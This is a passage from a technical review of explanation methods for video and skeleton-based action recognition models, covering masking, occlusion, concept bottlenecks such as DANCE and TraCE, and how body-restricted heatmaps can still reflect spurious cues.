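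The two networks also differed in size and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this difference in design. I3D had about 12.5 million parameters and the C-LSTM 1.3 million, and I3D was more accurate even in the eleven categories that Mänttäri and colleagues had chosen because the two performed similarly on them. The length penalty also often left the C-LSTM's mask too short to lower its score fully. The results describe these two trained networks well, but they are weaker evidence about convolutional and recurrent networks in general.

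### Covering a moving object

A temporal mask identifies important frames but not the important regions within them. Covering part of the picture with a patch can locate those regions, but a patch that stays in one place may cover a hand in one frame and the wall behind it in the next. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) makes the patch follow the object using optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between one frame and the next.

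For a clip of 112 by 112 pixels, the method places 196 patches on a regular grid in the first frame. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and follows the optical flow from frame to frame until it leaves the picture. Since a moving person fills several patches, the method combines each patch with the three whose movements are most similar. It then covers the combined area throughout the clip and measures the model's confidence.

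On R(2+1)D and UCF-101, patches that followed the flow scored better than fixed patches, with a lower deletion area (0.182 against 0.225) and a higher insertion area (0.688 against 0.644). For SlowFast on another dataset, following the flow improved deletion but worsened insertion. On R(2+1)D, it also put the brightest spot on the person more often (0.747 against 0.597), which makes the maps more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

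Covering a hand with a patch that follows it doesn't separate the hand's appearance from its motion. The patch could hide the appearance but preserve the motion, because it travels along the same path. A model that relies on the hand's path might still detect it from the patch, and its confidence would stay high. The map would then wrongly suggest that the hand was unimportant. Uchiyama and colleagues don't test for this.

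### Separate masks for where and when

Vasu and colleagues compute two masks for each clip. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value for every pixel in every frame, and the motion mask $M_m$ has one value per frame. Their method works most naturally with classifiers that predict a verb and a noun separately, such as "put down" and "plate". The verb is supposed to guide the motion mask and the noun the appearance mask.

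The method changes the clip in two steps. It first keeps the pixels in the appearance mask sharp and blurs the rest:

$$x^{\text{app}} = M_a\,x + (1 - M_a)\,\tilde{x}$$

where $x$ is the clip and $\tilde{x}$ a heavily blurred copy. It then replaces every frame whose motion value is 0.5 or less with a copy of the nearest frame it has kept, taken from the partly blurred clip. If the motion mask keeps only frames 3 and 6 of eight, the model sees two still pictures one after the other.

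Gradient descent adjusts both masks for 500 steps, so that the model keeps its original answer while seeing as little as possible. The quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{noun}} - \log p_{\text{verb}} + \lambda_A\mathcal{L}^a_{\text{area}} + \lambda_M\mathcal{L}^m_{\text{area}} + \lambda_S\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} + \lambda_D\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}$$

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
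| **Noun and verb** | Keep the model confident in its original noun and verb |
| **Area** | Penalises a mask that exceeds its budget of pixels or frames |
| **Smoothness** | Favours connected regions over scattered pixels |
| **Separation** | Penalises highlighted pixels in frames that the motion mask drops |

The area terms penalise a mask only when it exceeds its budget. STEP, an earlier method, also penalises masks smaller than the budget, which forces them to fill it even when the model needs less. The separation term is included because the model never receives the original version of a dropped frame, so highlights on it would be meaningless.

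Replacing a frame is an all-or-nothing choice, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. The method therefore feeds the model an exact copy of one frame but computes the gradient as if it had blended several candidates. This technique, called a straight-through estimator, introduces an error that shrinks when one candidate clearly outweighs the others or when the candidates look alike.

Vasu and colleagues tested the method on Something-Something V2 and on two sets of first-person kitchen videos labelled with verbs and nouns, EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+. They explained two networks, the convolutional TSM and the transformer TimeSformer. For one comparison, they added a motion mask to Extremal Perturbation, an older masking method. In separate deletion tests, they blurred pixels to test the appearance mask and froze frames to test the motion mask. The table gives the results for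 TSM, where lower areas are better.

| | EPIC-Kitchens | EGTEA | Something-Something |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deletion area, appearance** | | | |
| Vasu and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Extended baseline | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| **Deletion area, motion** | | | |
| Vasu and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Extended baseline | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| **Frames kept (%)** | | | |
| Vasu and colleagues | 24.5 | 37.9 | 22.1 |
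| Extended baseline | 61.5 | 61.6 | 64.4 |

The motion masks seem much better than the baseline's, but the separation term may exaggerate the difference. The motion test starts from a clip already blurred outside the appearance mask. The separation term empties that mask on dropped frames, so those frames are almost completely blurred. After removing the selected frames, the test has little except blur to replace them with. The model's confidence could then collapse even if it uses only appearance.

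An experiment on EGTEA fits this suspicion. When Vasu and colleagues added the separation term to a simpler version of the method, the motion deletion area fell from 0.48 to 0.08, which they interpret as a large gain in faithfulness. Part of the gain may be real, but repeating the motion test on sharp frames would show how much of it depends on the blur.

The two masks also don't correspond neatly to verb and noun. On 200 EGTEA clips, Vasu and colleagues measured how strongly the predicted verb and noun each influenced the two masks at the end of the optimisation. Typically, the verb had 0.85 times the noun's influence on the appearance mask, and the noun had 1.23 times the verb's influence on the motion mask, although the verb was supposed to guide that mask. They conclude that the gradients don't separate cleanly.

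A more basic problem is that the motion mask shows when the evidence occurred but not whether it was movement. In the two-frame example, the appearance model needs only the second frame, so a motion mask would keep that frame even though the model doesn't use movement. If the mask keeps several frames, the model may have relied on a movement or on objects visible at different times.

A mask that keeps at most one frame is easier to interpret because copies of a single frame contain no movement. Vasu and colleagues used this to look for shortcuts in 200 EGTEA clips. For the verb "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of 8 frames, and the classifier was about 90% confident. They suggest that the classifier recognises washing from static cues such as a sink and running water.

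The model predicted "wash" for only five of the clips. To test the suspected shortcut, Vasu and colleagues propose freezing each clip on its most informative frame. If the model uses the shortcut, its confidence in "wash" should stay high. They also suggest keeping the appearance and changing the path of the movement. Running these tests on more clips would give much stronger evidence than the masks do.

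Something-Something V2 needs a variant of the method, because its 174 categories don't split into verbs and nouns. Vasu and colleagues add a term that favours frames with a lot of optical flow:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = 1 - \cos(M_m, \bar{\phi})$$

Here $\bar{\phi}$ lists the amount of movement in each frame, and the cosine is highest when the mask follows the same pattern. On 50 clips, the correlation between mask and movement was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it. So if the mask picks out frames with a lot of movement, a user can't tell whether the model needed that movement or the extra term pushed the mask towards it.

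The selected frames alone were also rarely enough for the model to make the same prediction. In the main test on Something-Something with TSM, keeping only those frames preserved 13% of the predictions, whereas removing them changed 62%. TimeSformer did better, with 41% preserved. Many Something-Something categories depend on where an object starts and ends up, so a few frames from the middle may be necessary but not sufficient.

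### Finding important frames in a state-space model

READ, by Trędowicz and colleagues, finds important frames from how VideoMamba accumulates information, without changing the clip. The network keeps a running state, and at each token it shrinks the old state and adds something new. Suppose the state halves at each step, and the network adds 4 at the first step and 2 at the second. The final state is 4/2 + 2 = 4, and each step contributed 2 to it. READ calculates every token's contribution this way, using the amounts of shrinking that the network computed for that clip.

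The division is exact within each layer. To estimate each token's effect on the class score, READ combines many layers, which is approximate because later layers change the output of earlier ones. READ needs only one forward pass, whereas computing the masks of Vasu and colleagues took almost 12 seconds per clip on TSM.

Some methods favour particular frames because of the order in which the frames are read. On 300 clips from Kinetics-400, Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ranked the first frame as most important in 86.7% of clips. MambaLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network, did so in 67.0%, and READ in 28.0%. With 16 frames, chance would give about 6%. READ reduces this bias on Kinetics but doesn't remove it. On the other two datasets, Trędowicz and colleagues found no preference beyond chance.

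One of those datasets, COIN, contains instructional videos with marked steps. READ's most important frame fell inside the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on model size, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores. The improvement is modest, and the test mainly measures plausibility.

Trędowicz and colleagues also measured the difference between the insertion and deletion areas when they added or removed whole frames. On one size of VideoMamba, READ did better than MambaLRP on COIN (0.298 against 0.253) and slightly better on Kinetics (0.144 against 0.139). It did worse on Something-Something (0.154 against 0.184), which of the three datasets was built most deliberately around what happens to the objects.

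READ produces a single map, so it has the same ambiguity as the two-frame example. In a clip of someone opening a champagne bottle, the highlights stay on the bottle throughout. The model may have followed the bottle's movement or only recognised the bottle, and the curve of importance over time doesn't show which.

### Freezing one part of the body

Wang (2026), in *Kinematic Causal Attribution*, separates motion from shape for each part of a scene. The method works on point-cloud video, in which a depth camera or laser scanner records a set of points in three dimensions for every frame. It divides the points into 12 regions, tracks each region through the clip and creates three altered versions:

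- The region keeps its shape but stays frozen as it was in one chosen frame.
- All the region's points collapse into a single spot that follows the region's path, which keeps the movement but removes the shape.
- The spot stays still, which removes both.

Suppose the model's score for waving is 0.9 on the original clip, and changing the arm gives these scores:

| | Arm moves | Arm is still |
|---|---|---|
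| **Real shape** | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Single spot** | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Stopping the arm costs 0.4 if it has its real shape, but only 0.2 if it is a spot. The method averages these two effects, which gives the arm's motion an importance of 0.3. Removing the shape costs 0.3 while the arm moves and 0.1 while it is still, so shape gets 0.2. The two values add up to the full drop from 0.9 to 0.4. In symbols, with $\varphi$ for the original score, $\varphi_F$ for the frozen arm, $\varphi_P$ for the moving spot and $\varphi_0$ for the still spot,

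$$S_{\text{mot}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\varphi - \varphi_F) + (\varphi_P - \varphi_0)\big], \qquad S_{\text{shape}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\varphi - \varphi_P) + (\varphi_F - \varphi_0)\big]$$

Motion and shape interact, because stopping the arm has an effect of 0.4 when the arm has its real shape and 0.2 when it doesn't. The interaction is the difference, 0.2. Wang reports that interactions are large in real models and recommends publishing them with the motion and shape scores. Removing motion first and shape second would have given motion 0.4 and shape 0.1, while the opposite order would have given motion 0.2 and shape 0.3.

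To check the split, Wang made two tasks from real depth recordings of people. In the motion task, the two classes differ only in the speed of the right arm, which is slowed to a quarter of normal in one class. In the shape task, they differ only in the thickness of that arm, which is tripled in one class. Wang trained a separate model for each task and measured how much of the arm's importance the method assigned to motion.

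| | Motion task | Shape task |
|---|---|---|
| **P4Transformer** (attention) | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| **PSTNet** (convolution) | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| **Mamba4D** (state-space) | 0.92 | 0.61 |

The share was higher in the motion task for all three networks, so the method responds to the cue that defines the classes. This is a kind of planted-cue test, and a single heatmap can't pass it because it has no separate values for motion and shape. One weakness is that P4Transformer learned the motion task in only three of six training runs. The share was higher in all three of those runs, but in one the difference could have been due to chance.

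The absolute values are much harder to use. In two of the models, motion accounted for about 60% of the arm's measured importance, even though only the arm's thickness distinguished the classes. That figure alone could suggest that the models relied mainly on movement. But Wang notes that freezing an arm also changes its posture in most frames, so the lost movement may be only part of the reason the score drops. The models may also have learned to respond to movement even though it didn't define the classes. A 60% share is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it with the share for a model whose cue is known.

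Wang also warns against using a highlight's location to check for motion, because moving body parts tend to have distinctive shapes too. A map that highlights an arm for any reason will score well on a test that rewards marking moving parts. On P4Transformer, Integrated Gradients placed 55% of its positive importance on the moving parts, compared with 50% for Wang's motion score, even though Integrated Gradients doesn't distinguish motion from shape.

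Even the separate motion scores are sometimes high in unexpected places. For "high arm wave", motion importance was on the raised hand for PSTNet but on the torso for P4Transformer and Mamba4D. Those two networks may have used the body sway that accompanies waving. The tracked regions can also drift during fast movement, in which case the method would have frozen the wrong points.

The method doesn't transfer directly to ordinary video, because freezing a hand in a 2D frame would require filling in the background wherever the hand had originally moved, and any visible flaw in the filled area could change the prediction. Even with point clouds, some of the measured effect could come from how unnatural a frozen forearm looks on a moving body.

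## What restricting an explanation to body joints guarantees

When the judged behaviour is a movement of the body, developers may want explanations that refer only to the body. They can restrict the finished heatmap, the model's input, or the intermediate concepts from which the model computes its answer. Only restricting the input takes the background away from the classifier. With the other two, an explanation can consist entirely of body parts although the model still relies on the scene. (Developers can also train a model to highlight the body by adding a term to its loss, which is a separate approach with its own evidence.)

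### Masking the finished heatmap

Suppose a tennis classifier gives a clip a score of 10, with 7 points coming from the court and 3 from the player. A faithful heatmap puts 70% of its heat on the court and 30% on the player. A developer then sets the heat outside the player to zero and rescales the rest to total 100%.

| | Original map (%) | Masked and rescaled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Court** | 70 | 0 |
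| **Legs** | 15 | 50 |
| **Torso** | 9 | 30 |
| **Arms** | 6 | 20 |

The masked map is more plausible because all of its heat is on the player, but it is less faithful. It suggests that the score would vanish without the player, when 7 of the 10 points would remain. Masking also raises the legs' share of the heat from 15% to 50%, so a coach might conclude that the score depends mainly on footwork. The model still relies mainly on the court, because masking changes only the map.

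Masking could make a map more faithful if the heat on the court was a mistake, caused for example by Grad-CAM's averaging fault. But the developer would first have to establish that it was a mistake, which the map alone can't show. After masking, even a map of random numbers has all its heat on the player, so finding all the heat there is no evidence about the model.

Adding up the heat for each body part has the same effect if the totals leave out the background. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures*, used such totals to study how video models recognise basketball players by their free throws. They collected 4,583 clips of 120 professionals and made three versions of each clip. The appearance version shows the player with the background removed, the silhouette version shows only the player's filled-in outline, and the skeleton version shows a drawing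 of the joints. They trained separate models on each version, computed heatmaps with a method related to Grad-CAM, and used estimated joint positions to divide the heat among head, torso, arms and legs in every frame.

For the appearance model, the totals hardly changed during the shot, and the torso and legs had the most heat. For the silhouette model, the heat on the arms and legs grew as the limbs rose, while the heat on the torso stayed low. Lei and colleagues conclude that the appearance model relies on static cues such as the jersey, while the silhouette model follows the shot. But the torso and legs cover the most pixels, so unless the totals are adjusted for area, even a uniform map would give them the highest totals. Area is a weaker explanation for the difference over time, because the players moved identically in both versions.

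Lei and colleagues treat the heatmaps as support for their other experiments and not as proof. They warn that a highlight on a silhouette isn't direct evidence of pure motion, because an outline also shows posture. They count a highlighted region as possible evidence of a player's style only if it meets three conditions:

- It is stable across clips, games and camera angles for the same player.
- It differs between players in the same phase of the shot.
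- It matches a visible part of the free throw, such as the release.

These conditions help exclude random noise, but a program that marks whatever moves might meet all of them without using a model. This is because a player's free throws look much alike, different players move differently, and the body parts that move change with the phase of the shot.

A test that doesn't use heatmaps gives stronger evidence. Lei and colleagues trained models on clips of players in some jerseys and tested them on clips of the same players in different jerseys. The table gives the percentage of players that one of these models, MViTv2, identified correctly.

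| Input | Jerseys overlap between training and test | Jerseys differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Appearance** | 98.6 | 5.3 |
| **Silhouette** | 98.4 | 89.1 |
| **Skeleton drawing** | 97.8 | 94.0 |

The appearance model must have relied mostly on the jersey or on something that changed with it. The jersey is on the player's body, so a body mask would leave it in the heatmap, and a high total for the torso could come from the jersey or from the movement of the trunk. Restricting an explanation to the body therefore doesn't exclude shortcuts, even if the restriction works perfectly.

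Lei and colleagues had already removed the background from the clips, so the court couldn't influence their models. They don't report how much heat fell outside the four body regions, which would be useful to know even in their study. Heat close to the player could be legitimate, since the edge of the blank area shows the body's shape, but heat far from the player would suggest that the method highlights the wrong places. The share outside the body matters much more in ordinary clips. Reporting "legs 50%, torso 30%, arms 20%" would hide the tennis model's reliance on the court, whereas "legs 15%, torso 9%, arms 6%, outside the body 70%" would make it obvious.

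### Giving the model only joints

A skeleton model never receives the background pixels, so its heatmap can't highlight them. In the graph network of Yan and colleagues, each layer computes new values for a joint $i$ from the set $B(i)$, which contains the joint and its direct neighbours along the limbs:

$$f_{\text{out}}(i) = \sum_{j \in B(i)} \frac{1}{Z_{ij}}\, W_{g(i,j)}\, f_{\text{in}}(j)$$

Here $f_{\text{in}}(j)$ is the list of values at joint $j$, and $g(i,j)$ is the group that $j$ belongs to when the layer updates $i$. Each group has its own learned weights $W$, and $Z_{ij}$ is the number of joints in $j$'s group. There are three groups: the joint itself, neighbours closer to the middle of the body, and neighbours farther from it. For the elbow, these are the elbow, shoulder and wrist. If all three shared the same weights, the layer would use only their average and lose most of the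 information about how the arm bends. On Kinetics, accuracy was 19.3% with shared weights and 29.9% with the three groups. After each update across the body, a filter combines each joint's values over nine time steps.

Grad-CAM works on this graph as it does on a picture, with joints in place of pixels. If $A^k_{tv}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at time step $t$ and joint $v$, and there are $T$ time steps and $V$ joints, then

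$$L^c_{tv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{tv}\Big), \qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{TV}\sum_{t,v}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{tv}}$$

Yan and colleagues' network ends with an average over all joints and time steps, followed by one linear layer, so averaging the gradients at the last convolutional layer loses no information. The map is also finer than most pixel maps. The network shortens the time axis to a quarter of its length but never merges joints, so each joint, such as the knee, has its own value.

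That value can still depend on other joints, because each of the network's nine layers passes information one step along the body. Even the two ankles are only six to eight steps apart, depending on how the graph attaches the hips. By the last layer, the value at the knee can therefore reflect what the wrist is doing.

### What a joint map of a toddler shows

Chun, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment and Early Prediction of Gross Motor Performance in Toddlers*, filmed more than 140 children aged 18 to 35 months climbing stairs, going down stairs, throwing a ball and standing on one foot. Raters graded each attempt as "bad", "good" or "perfect". A pose estimator located 17 joints per frame, and the researchers trained a separate graph network for each task. Accuracy ranged from 60% for standing on one foot to 78% for climbing stairs.

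The Grad-CAM map is a grid of 17 joints by 80 frames, or 1,360 cells. In one "bad" attempt at climbing, the values for the arms and head rose when the child fell and grabbed the stairs. Those values were lower while the child wandered and looked back at the assistant than while the child climbed. In a "perfect" attempt, the legs had high values throughout. Chun and colleagues also counted how often each body part contained the joint with the highest value. The arms did so more often in poor attempts at climbing, which they attribute to children crawling up the stairs when they had difficulty walking.

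This reading is plausible, but the article reports no deletion or randomisation test of the maps. A network could well recognise crawling by the arms, but a program that marked movement would probably highlight a falling child's arms too. The counts should also be compared with chance. In the usual set of 17 joints, five are on the head and three on each limb, so a map of random numbers would put the brightest joint on the head in about 29% of frames and on each limb in about 18%.

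Even a faithful map doesn't necessarily show which body parts are more deficient in a child, although Chun and colleagues say their maps allowed them to identify this. A child who crawls upstairs may be using the arms well to make up for weak legs or poor balance. The highlighted arms would then be good evidence for the grade "bad", but a physiotherapist who treated them would be treating the wrong part of the body.

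### Two methods, two rankings of the joints

Restricting the input to joints also doesn't guarantee that the map correctly shows which joints the model used. *Choose Your Explanation* (Tempel, Groos and colleagues, 2024) compared Grad-CAM with SHAP on two graph networks, one that recognised everyday actions and one that assessed infants' risk of cerebral palsy from their spontaneous movements. SHAP estimates how much the output changes, on average, when a feature is added to different combinations of the other features. Values from reference clips replace the missing features.

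In part of a clip of someone picking something up, SHAP gave the most importance to the head and shoulders, while Grad-CAM emphasised the left arm and leg. The two methods also disagreed when Tempel and colleagues ranked the joints over 316 clips. The researchers tested the rankings by altering the network's connections at the highest-ranked joints first. For the everyday actions, following either ranking lowered accuracy more than a random order did, even though the rankings disagreed about which joints matter. Following Grad-CAM's ranking lowered accuracy more than following SHAP's. The researchers acknowledge that their test may favour Grad-CAM, and that averaging over a whole clip can hide joints that matter only briefly.

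Grad-CAM's map also depended on the layer used to compute it. The reference map came from an attention layer near the end of each network. Its correlation with a map from the convolutional layer feeding that attention layer was only 0.24 for everyday actions and −0.13 for infants. The attention layer in the infant network weights whole frames, so its map highlights all the joints at an important moment. When Tempel and colleagues ranked the joints by that map, altering them gave erratic results. Someone who saw the map without knowing about the layer could easily mistake information about timing for information about joints.

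Both networks received each joint's position, velocity and acceleration, as well as the bones between joints, in separate branches. SHAP can score these inputs separately, while Grad-CAM gives one value per joint after the branches merge. Velocity is calculated from positions, so its score may not separate movement from posture. Tempel and colleagues warn that SHAP usually assumes features are independent, which can dilute the importance of related ones.

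### What disappears with the objects

A skeleton leaves out objects and scenery, such as the ball a child throws or the stairs a child climbs. Yan and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance by comparing their model with published results for networks that used pixels or optical flow. They also made the comparison on 30 Kinetics categories, chosen because they depend strongly on body movement.

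| Input | All 400 categories (%) | 30 categories of body movement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Pixels** | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| **Optical flow** | 49.5 | 72.8 |
| **Skeleton** | 30.7 | 72.4 |

Yan and colleagues attribute the large gap across all categories to the many actions that require recognising objects and scenes. That is probably the main reason, though the pose estimator may also work better in the 30 categories if more of the body is visible. The models are old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller today, but even a better network couldn't recognise an object that has no effect on the joint coordinates.

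The toddlers' results don't clearly show that restricting the model to body joints reduces accuracy. The ball-throwing model was right 68% of the time, less than either stairs model but more than the model for standing on one foot, which involves no object. Perhaps the ball's flight adds little information beyond the arm movement, or perhaps the tasks differ in difficulty for other reasons.

The restriction to body joints hides the walking frame, but it also hides legitimate evidence that a physiotherapist would want. In the rehabilitation clinic, a skeleton may show a patient's hands at hip height, but it doesn't directly show whether the patient is pushing on the armrests. The restriction also doesn't completely remove the scene's influence, because the pose estimator still works from the full picture, and its errors and confidence values can carry information about the surroundings into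 the joint data.

### Making the prediction pass through poses

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, place the restriction inside the model. Their system, DANCE, is a concept bottleneck model, which first computes a score for each item on a list of concepts and then predicts the action from those scores alone. DANCE has concepts for movements, objects and scenes, and builds the list without human labelling:

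1. It selects keyframes from each training video, based on changes in pixel values, and cuts a short clip around each one.
2. A pose estimator finds the joints in these clips. DANCE discards sequences with low confidence or sudden jumps.
3. A clustering program groups similar pose sequences. Each group becomes a movement concept, which users see as a typical sequence of stick figures. A video gets the label 1 for a concept if any of its clips belongs to that group, and 0 otherwise.
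4. GPT-4o, a language model, lists typical objects and places for each action. Another model, trained to match videos with text, scores how well each phrase fits each video.

A pretrained video network, whose weights stay fixed, turns the clip's pixels into a list of numbers $x$. DANCE then computes the concept scores $z$ and the confidence in each action $\hat{y}$ with two linear layers:

$$z = W_C\,x, \qquad \hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W_A\,z)$$

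Training first adjusts $W_C$ so that the concept scores match the automatic labels. It then holds $W_C$ fixed and trains $W_A$ to predict the action, with a penalty that favours using few concepts. A concept's contribution to an action is its score times its weight for that action. These contributions add up to the action's score before the softmax, so this part of the explanation is faithful by construction. For a clip of a bench press, the biggest contributions came from movements that Lee and colleagues describe as lowering and lifting, and from the object "bench".

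DANCE loses little accuracy. In the table, the ordinary model uses the same video network without concepts. The version with verbal movements has the same objects and scenes as DANCE but uses GPT-4o's written descriptions of the movements.

| Dataset | Ordinary model (%) | Verbal movements (%) | DANCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KTH** | 89.7 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| **Penn Action** | 97.8 | 97.7 | 98.1 |
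| **HAA-100** | 73.5 | 65.3 | 70.7 |
| **UCF-101** | 88.4 | 83.7 | 87.5 |

Lee and colleagues also asked participants which of two explanations better helped them understand why the model had predicted the action. More than 70% of answers favoured DANCE in each comparison with three other methods. Participants also rated how well a concept matched the movement in clips that strongly activated it. The average was 4.3 out of 5 for pose sequences, 3.4 for concepts defined by experts and 2.3 for GPT-4o's descriptions. These ratings measure plausibility. They can help assess whether a concept has the right name, but they can't show whether the model detected the movement or the place where people usually perform it.

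### Can a pose concept contain the scene?

DANCE uses the pose estimator only to create its concepts and labels. When it classifies a new video, it computes the score for a pose sequence from $x$, which describes the whole clip, including the background. The score therefore estimates whether the movement occurs somewhere in the video, and the model may base that estimate on anything visible in the clip.

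Suppose 100 of 1,000 training videos contain a certain swing, and 95 of those show a baseball field. Of the other 900 videos, only 10 show one. A concept score based only on the field would be right for 985 of the 1,000 videos (the 95 with both the swing and a field, and the 890 with neither). If the swing is hard to detect, training may well produce such a score. The explanation would then show a swinging stick figure, which users would find convincing even though the model had detected the field rather than the swing.

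High accuracy doesn't show that each concept score contains only what its name suggests. If there are at least as many independent concepts as numbers in $x$, the weights $W_A$ can reproduce any linear classifier on $x$. The bottleneck then removes no information, whatever the concepts are called. The penalty on the number of concepts makes this less likely, but a score can still contain information its name doesn't suggest.

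Some of DANCE's results suggest that its movement concepts respond to movement. When Lee and colleagues reversed a video of someone bowing, the prediction changed to "burpee", and the main concepts changed to movements like standing up. The scenery was the same in both directions, so it can't explain the change. This is a single example, and other concepts may behave differently.

Lee and colleagues also tested DANCE on UCF-101 videos with altered backgrounds. For volleyball spiking, a relevant movement concept was active despite the new background, which is evidence that it didn't depend on the scene alone. But its weight for that action was zero, so it had no effect on the classifier's score for volleyball spiking. Changing the weight to 1 corrected 98 wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. Including pose concepts in the model evidently didn't guarantee that the classifier would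 use them. The ability to correct this is an advantage over a heatmap, because a user can find an unused concept and change its weight without retraining the model. The gain could be smaller on new videos if the researchers chose the weight after seeing the errors on these.

Users can also switch a concept off. In one clip, DANCE misclassified a cricket shot as table tennis, mainly because of the scene concept "table tennis club", and switching that concept off corrected the answer. But this would not remove any information about the room that the pose concepts might contain. A swap test could check for such information by changing the background, because pose scores that depend only on the movement should stay nearly the same.

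### Trajectories instead of joints

*TraCE*, which shares three authors with the DANCE paper, drops the restriction to joints because a pose sequence can't represent a moving object. It uses optical flow to follow points through the video and groups similar paths into movement concepts. A path can belong to a hand, a bottle or a second person. The rest of the system resembles DANCE, with object and scene concepts and a linear classifier.

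The difference is clearest on videos of people handling objects, where often only their hands are visible. On a set of such actions that differ in direction, accuracy was 84.9% for *TraCE*, 81.7% for DANCE and 86.6% for the ordinary model. On UCF-101, *TraCE* and DANCE both reached 89.0%. Users in the *TraCE* study rated trajectories 4.2 out of 5 on average and DANCE's pose concepts only 2.5, although pose concepts had scored 4.3 in DANCE's own study. The *TraCE* study included many clips of object handling, which put joints at a disadvantage, so such ratings apparently depend heavily on the choice of clips.

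*TraCE* also provides better evidence that the model uses its movement concepts. On actions defined by a direction, switching off the concepts for the correct direction reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 56.9%, while switching off equally many for the opposite direction gave 82.2%. The model clearly depends on these concept scores, and it couldn't easily tell the directions apart from a static background. However, the most active concept pointed in the correct direction in only 67.5% of videos. If that figure and the 81.1% accuracy cover the same videos, the model gave the right answer in at least 13.6% of them while its most active movement concept pointed the wrong way. Trajectory scores also come from features of the whole clip, so they too can contain information about things other than the movement they are named after.

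The table compares the three places where developers can restrict an explanation to the body, with DANCE as the example for concepts.

| Restriction on | What the explanation can highlight | What the model can still use | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The finished heatmap** | Parts of the body, including clothing | Everything in the clip | None |
| **The input** | Joints at moments in time | Joint coordinates, often with confidence values, and any traces of the scene in them | A new skeleton model |
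| **The concepts** | Pose sequences, named objects and named scenes | Anything in the clip that affects the concept scores | The concept layer and the classifier, but not the video network |

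## Why highlighted joints can still be spurious

If the clinic graded patients with a skeleton model and the heatmap marked the knee, the highlight couldn't come from a knee brace or the hem of a gown, because the model's input wouldn't include them. But the model still might not have used the knee's movement. The highlight could instead come from an error in the knee's coordinates, a different joint, or the camera angle. Some of these problems have been demonstrated and others are only plausible. The best evidence comes from experiments that change how a joint moves and measure whether the prediction changes.

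### Wrong and missing coordinates

A skeleton model can't distinguish a movement from a measurement error. *From Movements to Metrics* (Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen, 2024) cites errors of 1 to 7 cm for the Kinect v2, the depth camera that recorded the widely used NTU RGB+D collection of everyday actions. A constant error has little effect on a joint's measured speed, but an error that changes between frames can have a large effect. At 30 frames per second, a false jump of 2 cm looks like a speed of 60 cm per second. Such jumps are a plausible source of spurious highlights, though smoothing the coordinates reduces them. The size of the camera's error doesn't show that they affect any particular map.

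Pose estimators may also rely on shortcuts. If a patient's hand is hidden behind the armrest, the estimator might place it where hands usually are in its training pictures. The skeleton model's heatmap could then highlight a hand position that the estimator guessed from the chair.

Some systems fill gaps with zeros, which a model can mistake for real coordinates. Saleh and Tabatabaei (2026), in *Explainable Fall Detection for Elderly Monitoring via Temporally Stable SHAP*, centre all coordinates on the hip, so a missing wrist filled with zeros would appear to be at the hip. They also bring every recording to 100 frames, either by sampling frames or by adding zeros. If they add zeros, the number of empty frames depends on the recording's length, and a model could use that number to identify falls if they tended to be shorter than other actions.

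Setting joint values to zero can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. In *Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi (2026) trained a model to recognise 12 acted emotions from body movement. When they replaced all the values for one body region with zeros, accuracy fell from 27.1% to between 8.2% and 9.8%, depending on the region. Guessing would score 8.3%. Their data describe each joint's rotation with six numbers, and six zeros don't correspond to any rotation.

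That model's training data had no such gaps. A model trained on recordings with gaps might learn to ignore them or to use them in its predictions. In the clinic, for example, a walking frame could hide the ankles of weaker patients, and the model could learn to treat a missing ankle as a sign of weakness. The skeleton model would then rely indirectly on the walking frame, even though the frame is not in the skeleton data, and the heatmap would mark the ankle.

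### Heat from a neighbouring joint

Graph layers pass information between joints, so a highlighted elbow can reflect information from the wrist. Suppose a layer replaces each joint's value with the average of its own value and those of its direct neighbours. If the input values measure movement and only the wrist moves, the elbow still has a nonzero value after this layer.

| | Shoulder | Elbow | Wrist |
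|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **After one layer** | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **After two layers** | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

If the network then averages the three joints and multiplies the result by a positive weight, Grad-CAM distributes the heat in proportion to the last row. The shoulder and elbow get 52% of the heat, although neither moved. The map is exact for the last layer, but users will read it as a map of the input.

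The learned weights in real layers can make the mixing stronger or weaker. Tempel and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from the early branches of two graph networks with a map from near the end, and found correlations between −0.14 and 0.16. Mixing could cause such disagreement, but so could other differences between the layers, and Grad-CAM is less reliable in early layers. The design of these networks makes misplaced heat possible, but these correlations don't show how common it is. Computing gradients at the input avoids this particular problem because each input value belongs to one joint.

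### Camera angle, body size and recording site

Two-dimensional coordinates depend on where the camera is placed. A leg that points towards the camera looks short, and its movements look small. The cerebral palsy model of Groos and colleagues uses these coordinates. Its preprocessing centres the skeleton on the pelvis, adjusts for the infant's size and converts all videos to the same frame rate, but these steps don't remove the effect of a tilted camera.

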